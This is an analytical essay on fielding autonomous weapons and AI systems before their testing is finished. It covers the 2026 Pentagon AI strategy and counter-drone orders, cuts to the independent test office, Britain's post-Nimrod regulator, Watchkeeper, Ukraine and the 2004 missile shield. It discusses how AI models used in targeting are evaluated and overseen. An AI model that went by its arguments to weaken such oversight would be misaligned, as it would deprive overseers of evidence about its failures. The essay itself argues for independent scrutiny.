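The harm of going without a system is a reason for whoever decides to weigh the harm of delaying it against the harm of fielding it. That alone doesn't establish who should decide, since a company could use the same argument to press a cautious ministry to field the drone sooner.

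Combinations are more common in practice:

- Authority and knowledge without lives at stake: the official is entitled to decide and understands the date better than the company does, but is paying for punctuality with risk. The Golden Dome demonstration may turn out to be a case of this.
- Authority and lives at stake without special knowledge: drones are attacking a base and the attacks are on the news. The company can judge the need for itself and argue with the official about it, although the official still decides.
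- Knowledge and lives at stake without authority: a colonel whose soldiers are dying asks the company to skip a test that he has no power to waive. He may be completely right about the need. The company should help him to reach someone who can approve the exception quickly, and should not treat his request as the approval.

When all of the claims hold, the government has a strong case for fielding an unfinished drone, though not for demanding false test papers.

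### The orders of 2026

The Trump administration, which now calls the Pentagon the Department of War, made much of this case in written orders during 2026. The earliest was an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), which Hegseth signed on 9 January. He wrote that "Speed wins" and told the department to regard moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", but he didn't estimate either risk. Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.

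The strategy orders the department's digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers for the forces to get the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". A company that wants more time to test a model for military use therefore risks losing the sale. Much of the strategy concerns office software and planning tools, for which 30 days may be enough. But one of its seven priority projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work that runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. If a new model changed how a weapon behaved, Directive 3000.09 could require new tests, and the strategy does not explain how those would fit into 30 days.

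Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers", and told staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any "non-statutory" requirement, meaning one not written into law by Congress. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so on a plain reading the board might be able to waive even the duty to test, which the directive's own waiver clause leaves in place. The strategy doesn't address this overlap. It also has Michael's office set up the board, although Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

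The strategy calls for figures on deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but not for a count of failures or accidents. Officials who receive monthly reports on speed and none on accidents will probably pay more attention to speed.

The presidential memorandum of 5 June is more balanced. One of its four "pillars" is faster adoption and another is assurance, which covers testing and requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes performing adequately outside the intended operating conditions, so passing tests in good weather would not be enough. The memorandum gave the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. It also called for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

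Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither made any office responsible for assurance nor directed funding to it. The order about test methods partly addresses this criticism, but someone still has to run the tests. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of Directive 3000.09, which puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Frequent review should help the rules keep up with the technology, but a drone with a two-year test programme could finish under different rules from those it started under. The developer and client would then need to agree which version applies.

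### The counter-drone memo

In a memo of 28 September, Hegseth applied the argument about delay to the narrower problem of approving equipment that detects or stops hostile drones. Even defences that are exempt from senior review need a radio frequency, a safety review, a legal review and permission to connect to military networks. Hegseth told approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk. An official who denies a request must send a signed, written explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led body that coordinates counter-drone work. Each obstacle must have a named owner, a timetable and a way to refer it to a higher official. If the approving official has not acted within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office, according to a department announcement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

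Some of the time savings come from avoiding repeated work. A service may not redo a safety review of the same system, in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change has created a new risk. Officials must also use test results and approvals from other services, ExecutiveGov reported. Skipping a repeat review loses little if the conditions are the same. But a jammer that was safe at a desert camp might not be safe beside a city airport, and somebody has to notice that the use has changed.

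The memo also allows interim approval, which lets operators use a system for a limited time or under conditions while the longer paperwork continues. Officials may grant it when testing points to "low or manageable risk", so they need some test evidence first. The memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise the safety of the public or the troops. Of the orders issued in 2026, this one makes the best use of the claim that delay is dangerous, because it ties the claim to a particular threat and still requires evidence about the system.

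The announcement's weak point is that it requires a written reason for refusing a request but mentions no such duty for granting one. The rule corrects a real bias towards inaction, but it may introduce the opposite bias. A busy official could approve a doubtful jammer with just a signature, while refusing it would mean sending a signed explanation to a task force set up to speed such equipment along. Requiring a short explanation for either decision would be fairer.

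In November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance, dated the 5th. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" and report them to the task force. The corrections she described all concerned lawyers. The new version drops references to a deputy general counsel for the unmanned systems programmes, sends completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser, and removes a line that would have had the deputy help coordinate a fielding review. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes, which do not appear to alter the 30-day rule or the duty to explain denials.

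### The money, the new command and a missed date

The roughly $55 billion requested for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones for the Pentagon, is more than 240 times the group's budget for the year before. Congress has so far been much less generous. The administration put $53.6 billion for drones, nearly the group's whole request, into a separate $350 billion package that Republicans would have had to pass through a special budget procedure. The Senate's appropriators instead offered the group an additional $3 billion in the ordinary defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is still more than 13 times the group's previous budget.

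The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has a firm deadline of October 2027 but an uncertain legal basis. Vincent reported that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. But according to a law firm's analysis in National Law Review, the president can create one and notify Congress within 60 days, though the command's special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 7 January 2027 as the latest date for nominating a commander. Under the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. By early December, support in Congress for the command looked tenuous and the special budget procedure appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

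Owen West and Max Strasiser, who are preparing the command, wrote in a letter of 19 October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that the military would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which ones to buy in quantity, MeriTalk reported. Developers can welcome evidence from competitions and exercises, but combat performance comes too late to protect the soldiers and bystanders present when a system first fails. The two men also did not say in the letter when operational testing would begin.

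The department has missed a deadline of its own. The January strategy required the users of its seven priority projects to give initial demonstrations within six months, by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the date had passed without any statement from the department about where the projects stood. The delay may have had good reasons, but a department that doesn't explain its own missed deadline is poorly placed to treat a supplier's documented request for three more weeks as defiance.

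### The testing rules also come from the government

The best objection to the government's case accepts that elected governments should decide how much risk to take. They have already made many of these decisions in directives and laws that require tests. A programme manager who wants to skip a required test to meet a deadline is one official, and the rules he wants to skip also carry the authority of the state. A company that insists on a test required by Directive 3000.09 is following the government's policy at least as faithfully as he is.

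There is plenty of evidence that the state is divided. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and add testing criteria. The bill would require ways for an operator to intervene or shut a weapon down, and a central record of failures and near misses. It would also require the operational test office to ensure that systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. But the administration's budget request proposed to cut that office's funding by two-thirds, in the same year that the administration sought $55 billion for the group developing the weapons. If Congress agreed to both, the office would have to test far more systems with far fewer testers.

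Congress wants speed as well as caution. The same Senate committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, and the House version of the bill leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The executive branch is divided too. The Cipher Brief, citing news stories, reported that the White House chief of staff had overruled the Pentagon so that the National Security Agency could keep a contract with Anthropic without the "any lawful use" clause the Pentagon had insisted on.

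Officials can reasonably reply that the department wrote Directive 3000.09 and may rewrite it, and that a waiver signed by an official with the authority to grant it is as much a decision of the state as the rule it sets aside. A company cannot obey only the officials it agrees with. The department can also lift restrictions it imposed on itself, and Hegseth made a version of this point in the corrected memo when he wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

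The objection is therefore strongest while a testing rule is in force and nobody with the necessary authority has waived it. An informal order to hurry, or a general's known impatience, does not change the rule. After a valid waiver, the company can no longer argue that the government requires the test, and must base its objection on what it knows about the drone. Neither Hegseth nor the Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that Congress has put into law, unless the law allows it. So when a client tells the company to skip a test, the company should ask which rule requires the test, who may waive that rule, and whether that person has signed a waiver.

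## Two middle courses: limited release and independent approval

If a company has only half tested a drone and a ministry has fixed the delivery date, they have two options between full release and no release. They can agree on a limited release, in which troops get a restricted version on time and the company learns from how it performs. They can also have a body that neither sells the drone nor ordered it judge the evidence and decide whether the drone is ready. Most programmes would need some of both, because somebody has to decide when to lift the restrictions.

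### Tools for limiting a release

The company and the client should settle the readiness criteria before anyone announces a date. Once a minister names a month in public, both sides are tempted to pick criteria that the system can meet by then. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that some programmes on the Pentagon's fast purchasing route began with technologies that needed more time to develop.

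The criteria should also be few. Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone, had 1,910 system requirements. By September 2021, more than a decade after its first British flight, only 48 percent had full acceptance, and another 17 percent had been deleted or traded away, according to written evidence to the UK Parliament. A commander cannot use a list that long to decide whether to fly tomorrow. A one-page list of the few failures that would stop a release, with a maximum rate for each, would be more useful.

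Tying payment to test results reduces the company's motive to hurry. On large American programmes the Pentagon already buys a small first batch, and its independent test office reports on the tests before officials decide on full production. But a company paid for passing a test benefits if the test is easy. The contract should therefore pay for running the tests properly, whatever the result, and someone other than the company should score them.

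The client can also restrict where a system operates or what it does. In the 1990s the Pentagon's test office insisted on trials of the C-17 transport aircraft dropping large numbers of paratroopers while flying in close formation. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) reported that the trials confirmed the aircraft had limitations in this role, and that the Army had still not approved such drops. The C-17 could still fly other missions. A restriction like this works only if testers know where the fault appears.

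Having a person approve each action works as a limit only if that person has time to think. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the magazine, officers put the system's error rate at about 10 percent, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of that account. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that human review becomes a formality when a machine produces thousands of recommendations.

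Approval also needs a working radio link. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations. The client therefore has to decide in advance what the drone does when the link drops. If it carries on by itself, the limit no longer applies in the conditions that testers found hardest to reproduce.

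An interim approval, which Hegseth's counter-drone memo allows, should expire on a set date unless someone brings new evidence, because troops come to depend on equipment they already have and officials dislike taking it away. Renewing the approval on the old evidence would make a temporary permission permanent without anyone deciding that the system was ready.

A signed risk acceptance doesn't change the drone, so its value depends on how precisely it describes the hazard. An official who signs a statement that the drone may mistake tractors for tanks in low sun, at roughly a given rate, until a given date, may decide to fly it only at midday. Signing for "residual software risk" would tell the official very little. A copy should travel with the drone so that the lieutenant who receives it knows what risk her superiors accepted.

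### Trial and revision in Ukraine

Ukraine's drone war is the strongest case for releasing systems early and learning from use. Units at the front tell manufacturers what failed, often directly, and manufacturers send back a changed version, sometimes within weeks. When Russian jammers blocked one set of radio frequencies, drone makers switched to others, and both armies later began using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and need no radio link. It would have been hard to keep up by testing on a range, because the jammers kept changing too.

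*Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College publication, describes Ukraine as the last opportunity to test reforms under combat conditions before a war with a major power. It argues that if the United States waits for that war to reform, the country will have to adapt in an emergency and risk either fielding unvalidated systems or letting the enemy set the pace.

The method suits small attack drones for reasons mostly unrelated to Ukraine's rules. Troops use so many of them that a common fault shows up within days. Each drone is cheap, and one that loses its signal usually just falls in a field. Daily combat also tests the drones under realistic conditions. If flawed drones were withheld, troops under attack would often have none.

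Even so, use at the front reveals some faults more reliably than others. Operators notice when a drone never arrives, but if it hits a civilian car after misidentifying it as military, the video may look like a success. The factory also gets no reports from soldiers who died because a new drone failed, so the feedback it receives probably makes the drone seem better than it is.

In peacetime most of these advantages disappear. A navy might run an autonomous boat on a few dozen exercises a year, with its own personnel simulating enemy jamming, in waters that fishermen also use. The navy would learn slowly, and any harm from the boat's mistakes would fall on people who are in no danger from an enemy. Daniels thinks the military can learn from how private companies release autonomous features and use customers' feedback in later updates. But those companies may have customers using a product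 all day, and few military systems get that much use before a war.

Rare, grave failures are even harder to learn about from use. If a drone attacks its own side once in every 10,000 flights, a unit has about a 90 percent chance (0.9999^1,000) of seeing no such attack in its first 1,000 flights. It would then report in good faith that the drone is safe. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, the unit would need about 30,000 flights without an incident, assuming that conditions stay the same and one flight doesn't affect the next.

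Rapid revision makes this worse. If the manufacturer changes the targeting software every three weeks, flights with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one, and the manufacturer must partly restart the count. Frequent updates help Ukrainian drones beat jammers, but they also make it harder to show that the drones almost never do something terrible. That tradeoff may be acceptable for a drone carrying a small charge over a trench line, but it would be a poor one for an autonomous interceptor near civilian air routes.

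Faster testing could recover part of what peacetime users lose, without requiring troops to fight with an unfinished product. A 2025 War on the Rocks article argued for looking for bad interactions between systems earlier in design, because large joint trials followed by months of repairs are expensive and slow. According to MeriTalk, GAO found in December 2025 that Pentagon policies did not fully match the practices of leading companies, which bring in testers early, test repeatedly and collect users' opinions throughout development.

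### The Pentagon's independent test office

With a limited release, someone still has to judge whether the limits are tight enough. For decades in the United States, that was mostly the people running the programme. In June 1983 GAO told Congress that the Department of Defense was fielding major weapons "with little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities", according to a summary of GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983). Testers were short of aerial targets and of equipment to imitate enemy electronic warfare. GAO was also concerned that decision-makers gave test results too little weight under pressure from the threat, national priorities and special interests. The data sheets sent to Congress omitted weaknesses.

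Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation later that year. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to a letter from members of both armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Lawmakers were responding to reports of conflicts of interest. Officials who wanted a weapon to succeed were overseeing its tests, and some weapons then performed badly in service. The director works outside the purchasing organisation and reports both to the defense secretary and to Congress.

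The office approves test plans, and before full production it must report whether the tests were adequate and whether they showed that the weapon works in combat conditions. It cannot stop officials from buying or fielding a weapon that failed, as GAO pointed out in 1997. Its reports are independent, but the people who ordered the weapon still make the decision.

Evidence that the office improved testing is mixed for its early years and stronger for later ones. In 1988 GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* found that tests under the office's oversight still tended to make weapons look better than they were, and that the office had fallen short of what Congress wanted. By 1997, after studying 13 programmes, GAO concluded that the office had made tests more realistic and thorough. For one of these programmes, the Longbow version of the Apache attack helicopter, the office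 insisted that a company of older Apaches take part in the same gunnery trials and mock battles. The older aircraft had 34 friendly-fire incidents and the Longbow had none, which gave the Army much stronger proof of the Longbow's success.

Programme managers and service testers often thought the extra tests wasted time and money. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel accused the office of unnecessary oversight and excessive demands for detail. The next year the department asked Congress to reduce the office's authority. GAO opposed the change, saying it addressed perceived problems rather than documented ones, and Congress did not adopt it.

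Hegseth went further on 27 May 2025, without asking Congress to change the law. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he cut the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

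The reported size of the cut varies with the source and what it counted. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 staff beforehand, 82 civilian and 12 military. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Yet the unit-by-unit table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 posts in May 2025, falling to 30 in June before a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The recovery was uneven. The land warfare unit fell from 19 posts to 4 and regained only one.

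The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense reported that some had been cancelled or merged, and that the office had decided others no longer needed oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to watch more programmes on the fast purchasing route, which bypasses many of the usual steps. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to the lawmakers' letter.

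GAO credited the reorganisation with streamlining some processes. Its main warning, that weapons may now reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, came from the office's own staff, who have an obvious interest in having more staff. Some of what they described is still easy to believe. They had taken on programmes in fields they did not know, and the end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials argued both that the cut could speed up fielding and that it risked losing independent scrutiny.

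The loss of public reports may matter as much as the loss of staff, because the office cannot block a weapon and depends on other people reading its findings. According to the lawmakers, the department had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. The episode also shows that the office, though separate from the people who buy weapons, is still under the defense secretary, who can shrink it in a week.

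### Nimrod, Watchkeeper and the British regulator

Britain adopted independent approval because of an accident. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a crewed patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. BAE Systems and the ministry's own Nimrod team had prepared it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

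Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers (2009 report, extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*). So the Nimrod already had the paperwork and the outside adviser that a cautious client would ask for. The inquiry also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, which had shifted the ministry's attention from airworthiness to financial targets.

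The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, and the Military Aviation Authority opened on 1 April 2010. The Authority, which the individual services do not command, writes the safety rules for British military aircraft and audits the units and companies that must follow them. Haddon-Cave had also wanted it to take over the release to service, the document that permits a type of aircraft to fly in regular use. The government rejected that, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (Toy, 2014), so each service still releases its own aircraft.

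Two of the other changes bear directly on deadlines. Named "duty holders" at three levels, from the head of the service down to the unit, are now personally responsible for risk to life, and an officer who delegates authority over airworthiness remains responsible for it. Engineers in airworthiness posts can also go to the regulator without going through their commanders, so they have somewhere to take a warning when the ministry that set the deadline also employs them. American engineers working on secret weapons may not have that option.

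In wartime, duty holders may exceed the limits of a release to meet a specific operational need. The authority also had trouble recruiting, and the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* noted that the authority had never been fully staffed since it opened.

Watchkeeper was the first unmanned aircraft the new regulator reviewed. In 2007 the army ordered the aircraft, which was based on the Hermes 450, an Israeli drone already in service. It first flew in Britain in April 2010. The regulator approved the design in October 2013, and the release to service followed in March 2014, about three years later than planned, according to AIN's *UK Watchkeeper UAS Gets Delayed Green Light* (2014).

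That was a limited release. Aviation Week's *Cleared for Watchkeeper* called it an initial one, and the UK government's *Army cleared to fly next-generation eye-in-the-sky* said the flights it made possible would take place between 8,000 and 16,000 feet under military air traffic controllers. The army then sent three Watchkeepers to Afghanistan, where they flew a total of 146 hours before most British troops left (Trevithick, 2018, *The UK Has Spent Nearly 15 Years Developing Watchkeeper Drones*).

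Full clearance took much longer. After two crashes in early 2017, the army grounded the fleet until June, and flights resumed only under an experimental permit. In early 2018 the drone still had no full release, so sending it on operations would have required an emergency clearance. Janes (2019) reported that Watchkeeper reached full operating capability on 30 November 2018, although the ministry chose not to announce it at the time. Britain plans to withdraw Watchkeeper in March 2027, according to The Aviationist's *Watchkeeper Withdrawal Now Scheduled for March 2027* (2025).

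By 2018 the army had lost five of the 54 Watchkeeper aircraft it ordered, and it lost more later. Those losses suggest that the regulator's doubts were sound, and also that an initial release with height limits did not prevent accidents. No one knows how much sooner a looser regulator would have cleared Watchkeeper, or what losses the extra flights would have caused.

The ministry leased Hermes 450 drones for British troops to use while they waited, and these flew more than 86,000 hours over Iraq and Afghanistan. Eight had crashed in Afghanistan by 2013, but the fleet still served as a working substitute. When a client arranges a substitute early, a later delay is far less dangerous, and both sides can argue about the evidence without soldiers' lives depending on the answer.

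The authority has since loosened limits too. Cole (2025) reports in *RAF’s new armed drone given approval to fly freely over UK* that in 2025 the authority certified Protector, an armed drone, to fly over Britain, including populated areas. Earlier large drones had to stay in airspace closed to other aircraft.

### Whether anyone can do the evaluating

Independent approval depends on approvers who can keep up with the work. Kane and Chaudhry argued in August 2026 that the Pentagon's approvers cannot, at least for generative AI, the kind of model that produces text and recommendations. Central Command used such a model, Anthropic's Claude, inside the Maven targeting system to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI models to its most secret networks from one to eight,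 without adding evaluators, laboratories or lawyers to match.

The operational test office and the unit that develops the department's rules for responsible AI could do the evaluating, but both have lost staff. The department reportedly relies mostly on tests that suppliers provide. In the latest public accuracy figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven may have improved since then, but no independent measurement exists to confirm it. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* likewise says that the department has guidelines for testing AI but no active collection of benchmarks based on military tasks.

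Kane and Chaudhry separate two approvals that officials tend to treat as one, and they would speed up only the first. Security accreditation checks whether a program would endanger the network it runs on. It can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the supplier has replaced the model, so they would make provisional accreditation the normal route for fast-changing models, with continuous monitoring afterwards. Capability evaluation establishes whether the model does what the supplier claims, and how it fails. They say this check "cannot be relaxed", and that a model nobody has compared with human analysts should stay out of targeting.

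The distinction shows how a client can save months without giving up the most important evidence. However, the paper opposes relaxing a check that, it says, the department cannot staff. Applied strictly, the paper's rule would keep new models out of targeting until Congress pays for more testers, and a department at war would be tempted to waive it. The paper recommends that Congress fund independent test centres at universities and federally funded research institutes. Congress has already authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, but the department had missed the deadlines and set up neither by August.

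Until the testers exist, a more workable rule might be to let the scope of a release depend on how much evaluation the system has had. For example, a model with only the supplier's test results could be used to summarise maintenance reports, but not for any work on target lists until an independent comparison has been done. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) takes a compatible position, urging the department to accept more operational risk while modernising its testing and oversight instead of eliminating them.

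### An invented example: the patrol boat

In an invented example, a company is building an uncrewed patrol boat for a navy, which will demonstrate it to ministers in a harbour in ten weeks. In trials at 30 knots, the rudder sticks for about four seconds in 10 of 400 turns, during which the boat travels about 60 metres. The boat has made 600 turns at 12 knots without the fault. The engineers need six weeks to repair the steering software and six more to test it, so they will finish two weeks after the demonstration.

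If the contract already contains a readiness criterion, such as fewer than one stuck turn in 1,000, nobody has to debate whether the boat is ready. Testing takes six weeks because the company needs about 3,000 turns without a fault to be 95 percent confident of meeting that criterion, and it can manage 100 each working day. Without a criterion, the sales director will argue that the boat is ready because 39 turns in 40 went well.

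The payment terms affect how soon the navy hears about the fault. If most of the money depends on the demonstration, the company has a reason to describe the fault as minor and hope nothing goes wrong. The company loses little by telling the navy in week one if payment depends on the 3,000 turns instead, and the navy can then still change the programme for the day.

The navy could keep the date by showing the boat at 12 knots inside a roped-off area, where it would travel about 25 metres if the rudder stuck for four seconds. By then the engineers would have installed the repair and, if all went well, completed 2,000 of the 3,000 turns. Ministers would see the boat run below the speed given in the brochure.

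Having a sailor at a console approve each turn would add almost no protection. Human approval guards against bad choices by the software, but this rudder would stick after the sailor had approved a sensible turn. A separate switch that cuts the engines would help more.

The navy could grant an interim approval that limits the boat to 12 knots and expires four weeks after the demonstration. If the repair passes its remaining 1,000 turns, the navy approves the boat for full speed. If the rudder sticks again, the interim approval expires and the boat stays in harbour, even if an admiral has promised it to another port.

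The admiral would also sign a written acceptance of the risk that the boat may leave its course by 25 metres. After reading that figure, she might move the spectators' pontoon, which is planned for 20 metres from the rope. The safety boat crews should get a copy of the signed document.

An independent tester would probably start by asking why the rudder sticks at 30 knots and not at 12, a question that neither the company nor the project office is keen to ask. If the engineers have traced the fault to a signal that arrives late only at high speed, they have a reason for the speed limit. If they haven't, the limit rests on 600 turns without a fault, which show with 95 percent confidence only that the fault occurs in fewer than one turn in 200. The tester might still allow the demonstration, but with the harbour closed to other traffic.

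## Systems fielded to a date before their testing was finished

Three American programmes show what can happen when a government relies on automated weapons that people still have reason to doubt, but a deadline clearly cut testing short in only one of them, the national missile shield. A president named the year for fielding it, and the Pentagon cancelled tests. The Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, after about twenty years in service, and testers had already found some of its faults. Replicator was supposed to field thousands of autonomous systems in two years but delivered far fewer.

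### The missile shield ordered for 2004

In 1996 the Clinton administration adopted a schedule known as 3+3. Engineers would develop a limited national missile defence by 2000, and if the threat then seemed to justify it, the Pentagon would field the system within three more years. The plan was far more modest than the shield whose software Parnas had thought nobody could trust. Its "hit-to-kill" interceptors would destroy a warhead by steering into it.

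In *Incoming!*, Peters (1998) attributed the tight schedule largely to pressure from Congress. Republican proposals to require deployment as soon as the technology was ready had twice failed in the Senate that year by a single vote. There was also evidence of a real threat. That summer North Korea fired a three-stage missile over Japan, and John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, admitted that the launch had surprised the intelligence agencies.

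By then the Pentagon had already received a warning about haste. After several missile defence projects failed flight tests, the heads of three Pentagon offices, including the operational test office, asked for an outside review in 1997. Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff, led the panel of 16, which finished its report in February 1998. The panel concluded that the programmes were suffering from a "rush to failure", according to *Panel Criticizes U.S. 'Rush' To Deploy Missile Defense Systems* (Cerniello, 1998).

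The phrase described how hurrying had slowed the programmes down. Because the need seemed urgent, managers planned few flight tests and set them close together. When an interceptor missed, engineers had too little time to correct the fault before the next launch. Officials also treated a single hit as grounds for a major decision, such as buying missiles for operational use, according to extracts in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Missile Defence Comment and Developments* (1998).

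One programme the panel reviewed was THAAD, a system to protect troops from shorter-range missiles. Its managers first scheduled 20 flight tests in two years, then cut the number to 13 to avoid further delay. By the end of 1998 the Pentagon had spent $4 billion on THAAD, which had failed to hit a target in all five attempts. The national system had a more difficult task, and the panel considered its schedule even more severe. That schedule allowed for 16 flight tests by the end of 2003, whereas Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s, had 111. Philip Coyle, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, wrote that the programme would have to compress 10 or 12 years of work into six.

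The panel wrote that high technical risk was "far more likely to cause program slips, increased costs and even program failures" than to get a weapon into service sooner. It based this on its members' long experience of complex weapons and did not compare hurried programmes with unhurried ones.

Supporters of missile defence rejected the diagnosis. Spring (1998), in *The ABM Treaty--Not Political Pressure*, argued that the danger of attack, not politics, was driving the schedule. Frank Gaffney of the Center for Security Policy, a Washington think tank, called the panel's findings "absurd" and blamed the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. Hamre told senators that neither more money nor relief from the treaty would speed up the work much. Spring may have been right about the motive, but a rushed schedule leaves engineers too little time between flights whatever the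 reason for it.

The warning had some effect. In January 1999 Defense Secretary William Cohen moved the target date from 2003 to 2005, the Arms Control Association reported. When the panel looked again that November, it found that the plan had improved. Interceptors now had to hit their targets twice before a review in June 2000, so the decision depended on test results as well as the date. But the tests were falling behind schedule while the review date had not moved, and official guidance still put great emphasis on June.

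The engineers were also short of hardware. When a guidance component failed in the vehicle for one flight test, they took a replacement from the vehicle for the next, according to the Arms Control Association's text of the *National Missile Defense Review Committee Report*. The test range had only one launcher, so they could not test two interceptors in flight together, which the real system would require. By June 2000 the panel thought the programme was on track for the earliest possible capability but still considered the 2005 date high risk.

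### The order to field and the tests that followed

On 17 December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that he had ordered the first interceptors to enter service in 2004, a year ahead of Cohen's revised target. He called them a "starting point" for better defences. Recent test results did little to justify the earlier date. An interceptor had failed that month because of its booster rocket. In the previous test, a transponder on the mock warhead had transmitted its location early in the flight, which no enemy warhead would do, according to *Anti-Missile Tests Off* (2003).

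Within weeks of the president's decision to rely on the interceptors, the Missile Defense Agency, which ran the programme, had cancelled its next two tests. By 2004, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group critical of the programme, the agency had dropped four of the six intercept tests it had planned to hold by October of that year, and nine of 20 overall. The group blamed the pressure to deploy.

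By the end of 2002, the interceptors had hit their targets in five of eight attempts, all under scripted conditions and with few decoys. Even if those tests had been realistic, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 25 to 91 percent. Thomas Christie, the Pentagon's test director in 2003, wrote that the system "has yet to demonstrate significant operational capability", according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Systems Not Ready for Action, Pentagon Says*. His predecessor, Coyle, agreed, and argued in *Is Missile Defense on Target?* that the president's order had lowered the standard for an effective weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* (2004) called on the agency to halt deployment and on Congress to require realistic tests first.

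The agency went ahead, and GAO found that by the end of September 2004 the agency had done the work needed to field an initial capability. On 15 December it held its first flight test in two years, but the interceptor failed to launch. Isaacs (2005) pointed out in *The Pathetic State of National Missile Defense* that the flight would have been the first to combine the new operational booster with the vehicle that destroys the warhead. The agency called the fault a "minor glitch". It was due to finish installing the first ten interceptors, in Alaska and California, the following month.

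A year later the agency still had ten interceptors in place, half the number it had planned. GAO reported that time pressure had led the agency away from basing decisions on proven knowledge, and that the system's performance could not be verified because its flight tests were late.

### Whether a partly tested shield is better than none

Defenders of the 2004 date pointed out that the United States had no reliable protection against a long-range missile. The Heritage Foundation, which thought the Welch panel had overstated the technical risk, argued that Americans would remain vulnerable until the government deployed some system. In April 2004 Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, the agency's director, told senators that there were "very high odds" of destroying the missiles it expected to face. North Korea was the main threat behind the date, but according to the Arms Control Association it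 had not yet flight-tested a missile of the necessary range.

The argument is stronger for an interceptor than for an armed drone, because a miss usually leaves the city below no worse off than it would have been with no shield. Firing several mediocre interceptors at one warhead can also give high odds of a hit. If each hits five times in eight, at least one of four should hit about 98 percent of the time. That calculation assumes the four fail for unrelated reasons, which Parnas had doubted would be true of the earlier shield.

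The comparison with no shield also leaves out what critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists were asking for, a better-tested shield somewhat later. The Pentagon could also have put a few interceptors into silos as an emergency measure while keeping to its test plan. The "starting point" would then have produced evidence for the improvements that were supposed to follow. A president who believes the high odds may also risk a confrontation that he would otherwise avoid.

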